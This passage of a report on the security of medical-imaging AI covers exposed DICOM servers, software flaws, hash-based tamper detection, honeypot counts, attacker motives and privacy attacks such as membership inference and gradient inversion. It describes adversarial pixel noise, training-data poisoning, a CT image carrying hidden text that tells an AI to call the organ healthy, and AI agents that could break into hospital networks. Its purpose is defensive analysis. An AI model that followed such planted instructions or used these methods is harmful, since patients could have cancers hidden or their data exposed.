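|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 and 2016 | AuntMinnie | Every internet address | None known | 2,774 and 2,782 |
| 2019 | Mirsky and colleagues | Shodan search | None described | 1,849 DICOM, 842 PACS |
| 2023 | Yazdanmehr | Repeated scans from several networks | Yes, by undisclosed rules | 3,806 |
| Late 2025 | Huq and Alves | Shodan data with extra checks | Yes, partly by Shodan's own score | 3,627 |
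| January 2026 | Yaben and colleagues | Three passes over the internet, five ports | Yes, by published rules | 3,979 |

The methods differ too much to conclude that exposure has doubled since 2019. The 2016 scan found 50% more DICOM servers than the 2019 Shodan search, so the Shodan search probably missed many.

Decoys make the recent totals uncertain too. About 1,170 of the servers in Huq and Alves's count didn't return the code that identifies DICOM software. Yaben and colleagues treat a missing code as a sign of a decoy and removed 1,194 addresses for that reason. Applying their rule to the late-2025 count would cut it to roughly 2,450. But a real server with badly written software might also omit the code, and Yaben and colleagues checked only five ports, so their own total could be too low. There are clearly thousands of these servers, but it is much harder to say whether the number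 is rising.

Many of these servers may not belong to hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, and one of those five was still reachable in May. Five is a minimum, because registration records often name the internet provider instead of the customer. The servers can't all be test systems, since Yazdanmehr found personal information in 16.1 million records on the ones he examined.

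The counts for Britain, where several of the screening studies took place, are small. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 systems responding on the main DICOM port, while Huq and Alves found 75 servers across all ports. Worldwide, 44% of the servers Huq and Alves found used the main port. If the same share applied in Britain, about 33 of the 75 would have used it, which is close to Rapid7's count.

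These figures do not prove that a stranger could alter a scan. Yaben and colleagues stopped at the test message for ethical reasons, but they installed four PACS servers and two viewers in their own laboratory. In every basic installation, a connected client could use all DICOM commands, including the one that stores new images. Adding a false scan to such a server would be easier than replacing a patient's existing scan without leaving a trace, but an attacker would need to do the latter to hide a cancer.

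Warnings had little effect. About half of the services had stopped responding by April, but many had probably changed address. The team then notified vendors and the authorities, but fewer than 5% of the changes it saw in May were real security improvements. Most vendors were resistant or sceptical, and one marked the report as spam.

### Flaws in archives, viewers and scanners

Between 20 March and 17 July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed seven advisories about weaknesses in PACS, viewers and other imaging software on its *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* page. The scores in these advisories include separate ratings for loss of confidentiality (whether an attacker can read data), integrity (whether an attacker can change it) and availability (whether an attacker can stop the system working). Tampering with a scan requires a loss of integrity,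 but a high rating for integrity loss doesn't always mean that an attacker could change the image, because the rating may refer to program files or text records.

The clearest example of a flaw that permits alteration is in Orthanc, a free image server. CISA warned in *Orthanc Server* (February 2025) that versions before 1.5.8 don't require a password by default when remote access is on. An intruder could read or modify records, or shut the server down, and the flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Souvik Kandar, who reported it to CISA, told SecurityWeek that he had seen 615 such servers exposed to the web. At the time of publication, CISA had received no reports of exploitation.

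Flaws in shared toolkits can affect more hospitals, because manufacturers build the toolkits into their own products. DCMTK, a toolkit for handling DICOM files, was running on 1,477 of the 3,979 servers in the January scan. Yaben and colleagues describe a flaw disclosed in spring 2026 that lets a remote attacker run any code on the machine, which would be enough to change images stored there. Blue Goat Cyber's *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit* relays a CISA advisory on five flaws in the toolkit, whose possible effects include writing files, reading information and crashing the software. Whether an attacker could replace a scan by writing files depends on which folders the program can reach. Philips told customers in its *OFFIS DCMTK Advisory (Multiple CVE's)* (2026) that it was monitoring the problem, and listed exposed patient information and disrupted image storage among the possible results.

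A compromised viewer could change what one radiologist sees without changing the classifier's copy. CISA's *MicroDicom DICOM Viewer* of June 2025 describes a flaw in that program and rates its potential impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, but the user must first open a malicious file or website. An earlier advisory, CISA's *MicroDicom DICOM Viewer* of February 2025, reports that the program doesn't properly check that its updates come from the right server. An attacker could alter the update traffic and perhaps deliver a false update, but this wouldn't directly change any scans.

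Other flaws are less useful for tampering. According to Blue Goat Cyber's *OHIF Viewers DICOM*, a crafted link could steal a clinician's login token from some versions of a web-based viewer. The thief would then have the clinician's access rights, which in a viewer probably means reading scans. Two more flaws only cause disruption. CISA's *Grassroots DICOM (GDCM)* (2026) describes one in an imaging library, and Blue Goat Cyber's *Medixant RadiAnt DICOM* describes one that crashes a viewer.

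Scanners themselves appear less often. *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) reports a US recall over how a connected image-processing server authenticates its users. Faulty authentication might let an attacker read or alter scans, depending on what the server allows its users to do.

In the January scan, 700 of the DCMTK servers were still running unpatched versions with a serious flaw that had been public since 2022.

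### Encryption and separate networks

TLS encrypts data between two machines and, when properly set up, detects any changes made in transit. It would have prevented the hospital testers from reading or altering the scan as it crossed the network. Huq and Alves note that DICOM has supported TLS since 1999, but only 5 of the 3,627 servers they counted used the port reserved for it. A few more may use TLS on other ports. The figure is also a poor guide to hospitals in general, since those that encrypt their traffic probably also keep their servers off the internet.

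A secure connection protects a scan only while it is being sent. An intruder with a stolen password can change a scan in the archive, which will then send the altered file to the radiologist over a secure connection.

Hospitals can put scanners and archives on a separate part of their network, behind a firewall that accepts connections only from approved machines. Yaben and colleagues think that none of the servers they found needed to be directly reachable from the internet, and they recommend a virtual private network (VPN) for people who connect from outside. Complete isolation isn't practical, because doctors in other departments have to see the images. Mirsky and colleagues also note that the computer of the assistant who schedules scans often connects to both the PACS and the internet. A classifier that runs in a vendor's cloud needs another connection through the firewall.

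DICOM's own method of restricting connections is very weak. A server can be set to accept only machines that give a recognised "AE title", but this is just a name that DICOM software sends in plain text, so anyone who has seen one can copy it.

### How a hash reveals a change

Encryption and separation are meant to keep an attacker away from the image. The hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing at capture reveals whether someone reached it anyway. It works like this:

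1. The scanner produces the image file, F, and computes its hash, h = H(F). A widely used function called SHA-256 always gives a code of 256 bits, however large the file is.
2. The scanner sends h to a register outside the archive, where other systems can add entries but can't change old ones.
3. Before the classifier or the viewer opens the file it has received, F′, it computes H(F′).
4. If H(F′) differs from h, then F′ isn't the file that the scanner produced.

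Brightening a single pixel by one grey level changes about half of the 256 bits in the scan's hash. The chance that a given forgery has the same hash as the original is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The register has to be out of the attacker's reach, because if the hash were stored in the file's header, an attacker could alter the image, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. A digital signature removes the need for a register. The scanner signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. The DICOM standard allows signatures to be stored in the file.

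An attacker can still delete the signature. As long as most scans are unsigned, one more unsigned scan won't look suspicious. To stop this, the hospital would have to reject every unsigned scan, and it can't do that until all its scanners, and every clinic that sends it scans, can add signatures.

Ordinary work also changes files. Staff correct misspelt names, and archives compress images to save space. If such changes affected 1% (an invented figure) of a programme's 1,000,000 examinations a year, checking a hash of each whole file would raise 10,000 false alarms. The earlier example had only about 25 attacks a year, so people would soon stop investigating the alarms.

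If the hospital hashed only the pixel values and not the header, the check would miss someone swapping the names on two women's mammograms. It would be better to sign the pixels together with the patient's identifier, and have authorised staff sign again whenever they correct the identifier. But anyone who steals the right password could then approve changes, and the hospital test showed how easily passwords can leak.

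A mismatch doesn't restore the original image either. The hospital needs an untouched backup, or has to call the woman back for another mammogram.

### When the hash matches and the image is false

A hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the scanner computed the hash, so it can't detect anything that went wrong earlier, such as the crafted patch fixed to a camera lens. Someone could also photograph a picture of another person's mole, or have a friend lie in the scanner under the patient's name. In each case the device accurately records a false scene, and every later check succeeds.

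A compromised scanner is a bigger problem for hospitals. A computer attached to the scanner, typically a Windows PC, computes the hash. In CT, software must first reconstruct the image from the X-ray measurements, and malware at that stage could remove a nodule before the PC hashes the result. If the PC also held the signing key, the forged scan would carry a valid signature, and staff might trust it more than an unsigned one. Mirsky and colleagues note that hospitals rarely update the software on CT scanners, which makes such an attack more than a remote possibility.

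The hash is weakest when the person submitting the image is the attacker. Suppose a clinic wants an insurer to pay for treatment that a patient doesn't need. It alters the image, computes the hash and sends both. The insurer finds that they match, but this shows only that nobody has changed the file since the clinic prepared it. A signing key locked inside the camera or scanner would help, because the clinic couldn't sign an edited file, although it could still point the camera at a false scene.

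For a screening programme, hashing therefore protects best against outsiders who get into the network or the archive. It protects much less against insiders who run the scanners, and very little against fraud by whoever supplies the images.

### What radiology guidelines recommend

There seems to be no published figure for how many hospitals sign their scans. The internet counts by Yaben and colleagues and by Huq and Alves don't show this, because the signature is inside the image file and neither team opened any files. Indirect evidence suggests that signing is rare. TLS is simpler to adopt, yet hardly any exposed servers seem to use it, and none of the six products in the laboratory test required a connecting machine to prove its identity.

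*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) contains the current security guidelines of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), and replaces a 2019 document. Four of its authors presented the guidelines at SIIM's 2026 annual meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, the document recommends encryption, backups, firewalls and VPNs. It also advises departments to turn off unused ports, allow only approved programs to run, and install security patches regularly. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* adds staff training and regular drills, since most successful attacks exploit human behaviour.

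At the 2026 meeting, co-author Reza Forghani also warned about discs and USB drives from outside the hospital. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that he advised hospitals never to load their contents without a careful check. He was mainly worried about malware and stolen data, but someone could also use a disc to bring in an altered scan.

Most of these measures are meant to keep intruders out and get a department working again after ransomware or a data breach. A hospital can justify them on those grounds without expecting anyone to forge a mammogram. They would also make tampering harder, but few would reveal that someone had changed an image. The AuntMinnie summary includes neither signatures nor hashes, perhaps only because it is brief.

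### How often anyone tries

The hospital test and the server counts show that people could reach images at particular sites, but not how many people try. Po-Hao Chen, the guidelines' lead author, told Healthcare in Europe that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments, but also that such attacks have "increased exponentially since 2000". The second claim may be true, but it seems hard to establish without such data.

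Honeypots come closest to measuring attempted access. Yaben and colleagues ran two for 324 days, from June 2025 to April 2026, one on their university's network and one on a cloud server in Frankfurt. The honeypots logged 23,405 sessions. Most had nothing to do with DICOM, and much of the traffic at the university came from its own network scanner. Filtering left 4,998 sessions.

Only 15 commands in those sessions were clear attempts to obtain patient data, and each requested every record on the server. An academic institution that describes its scans as harmless sent 12 of them. Two other sources sent the other three, or one for every 216 days that a decoy was running.

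Another 131 addresses, counted separately for each decoy, sent a test message, and most went no further. Yaben and colleagues suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoys and left, and Shodan had labelled both as honeypots. But the decoys' logs also include the researchers' own January scan, which sent a test message and stopped. Many of the other addresses may have been running similar surveys.

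All 15 commands were attempts to read records. The team reports no attempt to alter an image, but this is weak evidence that nobody wants to. The decoys mainly imitated the commands for finding and fetching records, so they may not have been able to record tampering. They also held 50 fake patients, which would not interest someone looking for a particular person's scan.

If the decoys would have recorded every attempt, the rule for random audits can be applied to their 648 days of operation (two decoys for 324 days each), in which they recorded none. It gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.7 attempts per server per year, which would still allow about 6,700 attempts a year across the 3,979 exposed servers. The decoys were open to the internet, so they couldn't have detected an insider or an intruder already inside a hospital's network.

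## The incident record and the motives for an attack

Decoy servers record only outsiders who find them over the internet, but a public account of an attack could come from anyone, including a hospital that caught an insider. As of October 2026, however, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attack on a classifier of diagnostic images. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2019 that nobody had yet found sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care, and that still appears to be true.

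The evidence for this comes from English-language news and web searches, individual entries in one incident database, and published analyses of safety reports on medical devices. These sources could easily have missed a case that was reported only in another language, in a court file, or in the free text of a device report.

### Claims that come close

AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a "confirmed" attack on software that screens chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England. Someone supposedly altered 340 to 400 images over about six weeks, although a radiologist reviewed every case, according to the report. The report names no author, trust or vendor. It claims that the trust notified NHS England and two regulators, but news and web searches found no second account. The other incidents on AI Security Wire's list also concern unnamed organisations. Unless the trust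 or a regulator confirms the story, it shouldn't count as a known attack.

Speakers at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology presented what Behrends, who covered the event, calls "real-world cases". One was an abdominal CT image with hidden text telling an AI system to ignore any disease and describe the organ as healthy. This method works on models that follow written instructions, but ordinary cancer classifiers don't follow them. Presenting the image also doesn't establish that anyone used it against a patient.

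Incident databases also contain entries that should not be counted as attacks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. Its entry *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) concerns Tordjman's laboratory study. Another, *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025), concerns a warning about language models in radiology. The monitor classes this entry as a hazard because no harm had occurred.

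Public accounts of attacks on AI are scarce in general. For *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues assembled a database of just 32 AI security incidents. The accounts left out so much about the companies and their software that the researchers couldn't study the attackers' motives thoroughly.

### What device reports can show

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, account for 594 of the reports, so most of the reports have nothing to do with cancer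 imaging. The paper attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its table add up to only 82%.

Two other analyses also found that most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events for 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries. They looked at 903 devices, including 692 in radiology, and 826 of the 903 had no entry in either source up to August 2024. The team sorted the problems under headings such as "computer software", "output" and "usage". No heading in its table is specific to security, so a report of tampering could have been filed under any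 of several of them.

These studies looked at device safety in general and didn't set out to find attacks. The reporting system would probably miss most attacks because it deals with malfunctions, and a classifier that misreads an altered image hasn't obviously malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. One such case doesn't show a malfunction, since a fifth of patients with that result should be healthy. Similarly, a classifier with 80% sensitivity should miss one cancer in five, so a single miss gives the hospital no reason to file a report.

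The reports people do file often lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Finding the cause can also take a full investigation. In one case, an analysis of a patient's heart scan was negative, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer eventually traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software.

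### How many attacks the silence allows

Let d be the chance that someone notices an attack, recognises it as an attack and makes it public. If there have been N attacks and each has the same independent chance of becoming public, the probability of seeing no reports is

(1 − d)ᴺ

This falls to 5% when N is about 3/d, so with no reports we can be 95% confident that there have been fewer attacks than that. (The shortcut works for small values of d. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20.)

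| Share of attacks that become public (d) | Attacks compatible with no reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | up to about 30 |
| 1% | up to about 300 |
| 0.1% | up to about 3,000 |

It is plausible that only 1% of attacks become public. Suppose someone notices the wrong diagnosis in 20% of attacks, investigates far enough to discover the tampering in 10% of those, and publishes half of what they discover. Multiplying these invented figures gives 1%.

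Whether 300 attacks is a lot depends on how many examinations classifiers have read without a publicly reported attack. Suppose they have read 30 million screening examinations. At one attack per 40,000 examinations, the break-even rate in the simplest version of the earlier worked example, there would have been 750 attacks. With d at 1%, we would expect seven or eight public reports, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1 in 1,000. With d at 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be 47%. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence against attacks at that rate if one attack in a hundred is publicly reported, but very weak evidence if only one in a thousand is.

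The calculation also treats attacks as independent, which they wouldn't be if one intruder altered many scans. Staff who discovered one altered file would probably find others, so it makes more sense to count intrusions than images. The alleged NHS case would count as one intrusion despite its hundreds of images. If it proved genuine, the upper bound at d = 1% would rise from about 300 intrusions to about 470, and the true number could no longer be zero.

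### Why an attack might never come to light

Screening programmes already miss cancers for ordinary reasons. At the MASAI trial's rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a programme that screened a million women would have about 1,550. That total would typically vary by about 39 through chance alone, so 25 extra cases caused by an attacker wouldn't stand out.

Reviewing individual cases might not reveal an attack either. When a woman develops an interval cancer, radiologists may go back to her last mammogram. If an attacker had removed the tumour from the archived image, the radiologists would see a healthy breast and reasonably conclude that the cancer had grown since. If the attacker had used pixel noise, the radiologists would see the mass and blame the software and the colleague who relied on it. They would have little reason to suspect the file in either case, and most hospitals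 probably have no separately protected original to compare it with.

Corrupted training data could be even harder to trace than altered scans. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical lung cancer classifier that misses early tumours mainly in certain demographic groups. Staff attribute the errors to a familiar health disparity, and an epidemiological review exposes the cause only years later. This example shows only how an attack could stay hidden, since it did not actually happen.

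Some attacks would be much easier to notice than others. Follow-up tests may expose a fake tumour, and a blackmailer has to contact the victim. The value of d therefore depends on the attacker's goal, and the lack of reports is weakest as evidence about attacks that hide a real cancer.

### What criminals do to hospitals now

Criminals do get into hospital systems. According to Healthcare in Europe, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organisations in 2025, more ransomware attacks than in any other critical infrastructure sector. Ransomware attackers typically encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key, and many also steal data. EU healthcare providers had at least 289 cybersecurity incidents in 2024, and ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of those that disrupted patient care.

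In one of the best-known recent cases, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs pathology services for NHS hospitals, in 2024. The disruption forced the cancellation of thousands of appointments and procedures. *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that the forensic investigation took nearly 18 months. Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust confirmed only in 2026 that the thieves had taken data on its patients. The investigation took this long even though the attack was obvious on the first day. A few subtly altered scans could be harder still to investigate, and might not prompt an investigation at all.

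Ransomware like that used against Synnovis can also stop a radiology department, although that attack didn't target imaging. If the PACS is down, radiologists can't open earlier scans for comparison, and new scans may not reach the classifier. Behrends mentions a case in which one phishing email forced a health service to use pen and paper for months. The harm to patients is usually delay, which can be as serious as a wrong diagnosis when the disease is cancer.

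These attacks are also some evidence of what intruders prefer, since many intruders had enough access to do serious damage and chose to lock or steal files. But comparing 460 known ransomware cases with no known cases of hidden tumours exaggerates the difference, because ransomware attackers usually reveal themselves to demand payment, while an attack that hides a tumour is meant to go unnoticed.

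### Insurance fraud

Fraud is the motive with the clearest parallel in existing behaviour. American insurers base payments largely on billing codes. Some providers practise upcoding, systematically billing for services that are related to the ones they performed but more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues call this rampant and cite an estimate of $250 billion for medical fraud as a whole.

Not all of this behaviour is plainly dishonest. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination of codes. It recommended billing instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension. The patient has those diseases, but the doctor has chosen the input to get the answer she wants from the insurer's software.

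Changing a code on an insurance claim is much easier than attacking a classifier. An attack on an image is useful only if the insurer checks the image, for instance by running a melanoma classifier before paying for a mole to be removed. Even then, it would be simpler for a dishonest clinic to send someone else's image. The clinic could also photograph the real mole from whichever angle gives the highest score.

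This kind of fraud would also harm patients differently from missed cancers in a screening programme. The clinic wants a false "malignant" result, so the patient may have an unnecessary operation, but nobody overlooks a tumour. A defence designed to prevent missed cancers might therefore do little to stop it.

Lawsuits offer a similar opportunity. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* quotes Tordjman warning that someone could use a fabricated fracture in fraudulent litigation. The forged X-ray would have to convince lawyers and expert witnesses, but not necessarily a classifier. A genuine X-ray of another person's fracture might work equally well. In both cases the other side could request the hospital's copy, so the fraudster might also need access to the hospital's archive.

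### Clinical trials

A drug company could use altered scans to make a treatment look better than it is. Regulators including the FDA have expressed interest in letting algorithms measure trial results. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a company could then add adversarial noise to the images taken after treatment. If a trial of 200 patients needed 60 to respond and only 57 did, changing the software's reading of three scans would be enough for the trial to meet its target.

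A company running a clinical trial could falsify the results, or find an excuse to exclude patients who did badly, more easily than it could add adversarial noise to the images. But an auditor who reran the algorithm on the stored images would notice if the recorded results didn't match. If the noise is in the stored images, the algorithm will give the same false result again and the company will pass the audit. Trial staff may also have legitimate access to the files, so they wouldn't need to break into anything.

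This motive probably fits pixel noise best. The company would still run a risk, because a radiologist or a second algorithm measuring the same tumours might get a different answer. Some of the people involved might not think of themselves as criminals. Finlayson and colleagues suggest they could be tempted to "adjust" a borderline result for a product they believe would save lives.

### Extortion over which scans to trust

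Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, describes a possible successor to ransomware in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*. Instead of locking data, the attacker tells the hospital that he has corrupted a small percentage of it and offers to sell a list of what the hospital can trust. Cuocolo argues that fake images would be very hard to remove once they had spread into training sets, earlier scans used for comparison, and reports.

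The scheme needs little tampering, because an attacker who proved he had altered five scans could claim to have altered 5,000, and the hospital might be unable to check. Content tampering would suit him better than pixel noise, because it would make doctors doubt every image they looked at.

But criminals already know how to make money from ordinary ransomware. A hospital with a clean backup could also find the altered scans by comparing files, unless the tampering had gone on so long that the backups contained it too. If the hospital had stored a hash of each scan at capture, it could identify any scan altered later without the attacker's list.

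The lack of public reports is more informative about extortion, because the attacker has to make himself known to the hospital. If half of all extortion demands became public, seeing none would suggest with 95% confidence that there had been no more than four. The true share may be lower, though, because hospitals might pay quietly.

### Harm to a chosen person

An attacker can harm a particular patient by hiding her cancer only if she has it, and in routine screening only about one woman in 200 does. The attacker would also have to alter the scan before the doctors acted on it, probably without knowing beforehand whether she had cancer. This attack is more realistic against a patient who is already having follow-up scans, since the attacker might know where a tumour is likely to appear.

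An attacker can add a fake cancer to anyone's scan. The false diagnosis could take a candidate out of an election campaign for a few weeks or frighten an executive during a negotiation. Further tests would probably show that the victim doesn't have cancer, but the attacker might have achieved their aim by then. However, a leaked report or a well-placed rumour could have much the same effect without any change to the scan, and a politician's doctors would be more likely than most to order a second examination.

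Falsifying a patient's records is usually an easier way to get her the wrong treatment than altering her image, so an attacker would have reason to alter the image mainly if he expected a second opinion. He would need to be persistent and well informed, with good access to the hospital. There are presumably few such attackers, but they would also be among the least likely to appear in any incident record.

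Tordjman raises the possibility that hackers could insert fake images to cause widespread clinical chaos. An attacker who only wants chaos can cause it with ransomware, which requires much less knowledge of radiology.

### Cheaper break-ins

AI agents, which can carry out long series of steps on a computer without supervision, may make it easier to break into a hospital network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports rapid progress in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). An agent that could find an unpatched server and work out how to break in would replace some of the skilled labour now needed to attack a chosen patient's scan. Someone with a grudge and little technical knowledge might then attempt it. The agent would also make it easier to deploy ransomware or falsify records, so attackers wouldn't necessarily choose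 to target scans instead. These tests measure what agents can do and aren't evidence that anyone has used one to attack a scan.

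## How attacks on classifiers bear on patient data

An intruder who reaches a hospital's image archive can copy scans, which breaches confidentiality even if every pixel is correct. The intruder can also alter scans, which compromises their integrity even if nobody outside the hospital reads them.

### Reading a scan and changing it

One password often lets an intruder both open and change files, because many staff need to correct or replace them. Mirsky and colleagues cite a researcher at the security company McAfee who showed how an attacker could exploit web portals for medical images to view a patient's 3D scan and then modify it.

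Data theft and image tampering have fewer protections in common than methods of break-in. A hash shows that a file has changed but does not stop someone from copying it. Encrypting stored files makes stolen copies unreadable, but an intruder logged in as a doctor sees the decrypted scan and may be able to save an altered version.

Mirsky and colleagues say that security policies in health care mostly address privacy, by controlling who has access, and largely leave out integrity and availability, although HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and the EU's GDPR both require organisations to protect integrity. It's not surprising that staff training concentrates on disclosure, because a theft leaves a hospital with a list of patients to notify, while an altered scan looks like any other scan. Controlling access also protects integrity, but not against someone who misuses legitimate access.

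### Whether stolen scans make attacks easier

Someone who stole patient scans could use them to train a substitute model, then compute pixel noise that fools it. If the scans made the substitute more like the real classifier, the noise would be more likely to fool the real classifier too, as in the earlier linear example.

Scans from one hospital probably wouldn't help an attacker much against a commercial classifier. Vendors usually train their classifiers on images from many hospitals, so one hospital's scans are more like the images the classifier is used on there than the images it was trained on.

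Attackers can also get plenty of images without stealing any, so a stolen archive would give them little extra except patients' identities. Mirsky and colleagues trained the networks behind their forged lung scans on only 888 public scans, and the universal noise pattern for tissue slides took 900 images. Researchers already work with far larger collections. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used two collections of chest X-rays, with 224,313 and 377,110 images, and a third of 480,323 mammograms from 23,253 patients.

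Stolen patient records help an attacker choose and reach a victim much more than they help to fool a classifier. An intruder who can read appointments knows when someone will have a scan. Mirsky and colleagues also describe luring a chosen person to the hospital, for instance with a false invitation to cancer screening.

### Improper use without an attacker

Patient data can also end up in AI systems without an intruder. On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine, an academic medical centre in New York, disclosed that people it didn't name had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools for research. They did this without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies, according to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026). Weill Cornell had found out on 6 September.

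The information included medical record numbers, the accession numbers that identify images within the hospital, dates of service, diagnoses and treatment plans. It did not include names, addresses or Social Security numbers. Weill Cornell said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people had accessed or misused the information.

This was a failure of confidentiality, or more exactly of permission, not an adversarial attack. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone altered a scan or tried to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A hash on every image would not have prevented the failure. The missing names offer some protection, but anyone who can search the hospital's archive can identify the patient from an accession number.

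Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and gave staff further training on the appropriate use of AI. Deleting records removes the stored copies but does not change a model already trained on them, and it may still be possible to learn something about the records from that model.

### Membership inference, step by step

A classifier is usually a little more confident about images from its training set than about new ones. Membership inference exploits that difference. Suppose an attacker has a woman's mammogram and wants to know whether a developer used it to train a particular classifier. The strongest current method compares two hypotheses:

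1. The attacker obtains reference models that resemble the classifier. Ideally, some of them have trained on the woman's mammogram and some haven't.
2. She gives the mammogram to the reference models and records how confident each is in the correct answer.
3. She fits one bell curve to the confidences of models that trained on the image and another to those of models that didn't.
4. She submits the mammogram to the real classifier, as an ordinary user would, and notes its confidence.
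5. If that confidence is much more likely under the first curve than under the second, she concludes that the image was in the training set.

Knolle and colleagues measure how exposed a single image is with the AUC of this test:

AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence with the image in the training set, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Confidence is measured as z, the score before the sigmoid function. Suppose z averages 3 with the image and 1 without it, which correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 73%, and both standard deviations are 1. The AUC is then Φ(1.41), or 0.92. If including the image raised the average z by only 0.1, the AUC would be 0.53, barely better than guessing.

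An attacker who tests many people also needs a very low false-positive rate. Suppose she tests 100,000 women, 100 of whom were in the training set ("members"). With a false-positive rate of 5%, she would wrongly identify about 5,000 women as members, so even correctly identifying all 100 actual members would be of little use. Researchers therefore now report the share of members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains.

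The harm from learning that a patient's data was used to train a model depends on what else that reveals about the patient. If a woman's mammogram is in a general screening collection, that reveals almost nothing about her. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so an attacker who had only a patient's blood test could learn the diagnosis by finding out that the test was in that data. An attacker who already has a scan that shows a tumour learns much less.

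Removing names from the training data doesn't prevent membership inference, because the attacker already has a record they can link to a person. *De-identification is not enough* tested a classifier trained on clinical notes with identifying details removed, and the attack still reached an AUC of 0.79. That figure may not carry over to images.

### A few patients at high risk

Knolle and colleagues tested seven medical datasets, five of which consisted of images. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. On average across all records, the attack did little better than guessing whether a record was in the training data. But in every dataset, it could determine this almost perfectly for a few patients.

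A few such patients barely change the average AUC. If one patient in 1,000 had an AUC of 0.99 and all the others had 0.51, the mean would still be about 0.51.

Larger models exposed more patients. On a collection of 16,523 skin photographs, the team counted the images for which the attack had an AUC of at least 0.95, treating each image as a separate person because the collection doesn't identify patients. The smallest network had no such images, and a larger convolutional network had 1 in 10,000. A vision transformer had 1 in 1,000 with images of 64 by 64 pixels and 1 in 10 with images of 128 by 128. This last model was also markedly better at diagnosis, so a developer would have to give up accuracy to choose a more private one. On one of the chest X-ray collections, the number of exposed patients also rose with model size, but the attack was less successful overall.

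The mammography result is the most relevant to cancer screening. The models learned to classify breast density without any cancer labels, but mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often among the most exposed 1% of images as in the whole collection. Mammograms showing extremely dense breasts appeared more than eight times as often. Both are uncommon in a screening population, and a model has to rely more on individual examples of rare features, so the women whom exposure would harm most were among those at greatest risk of it.

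These figures are for a very well-equipped attacker, who has about a hundred models trained with the image and a hundred trained without it. Each patient's score is also the score of her most exposed image, and the women in the mammography experiment had between 18 and 19 images each on average. An attacker with one stolen mammogram would usually do worse.

The team also ran a more realistic attack on two freely available chest X-ray models. They used a single reference model that anyone can download, and needed neither the original training data nor a graphics processor. The attack's AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals apart. An attack this weak would rarely justify a confident claim about one person, although a few people could be much more exposed than the average suggests.

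### Rebuilding images from what hospitals share

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their scans. A central server sends the current model to each hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own images and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes and starts another round.

The scans stay where they are, but an update depends on the images that produced it. In a gradient inversion attack, the server starts with random images x̂ and adjusts them until they would have produced the update it received:

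x̂ = argminₓ ‖ ∇L(x) − g ‖

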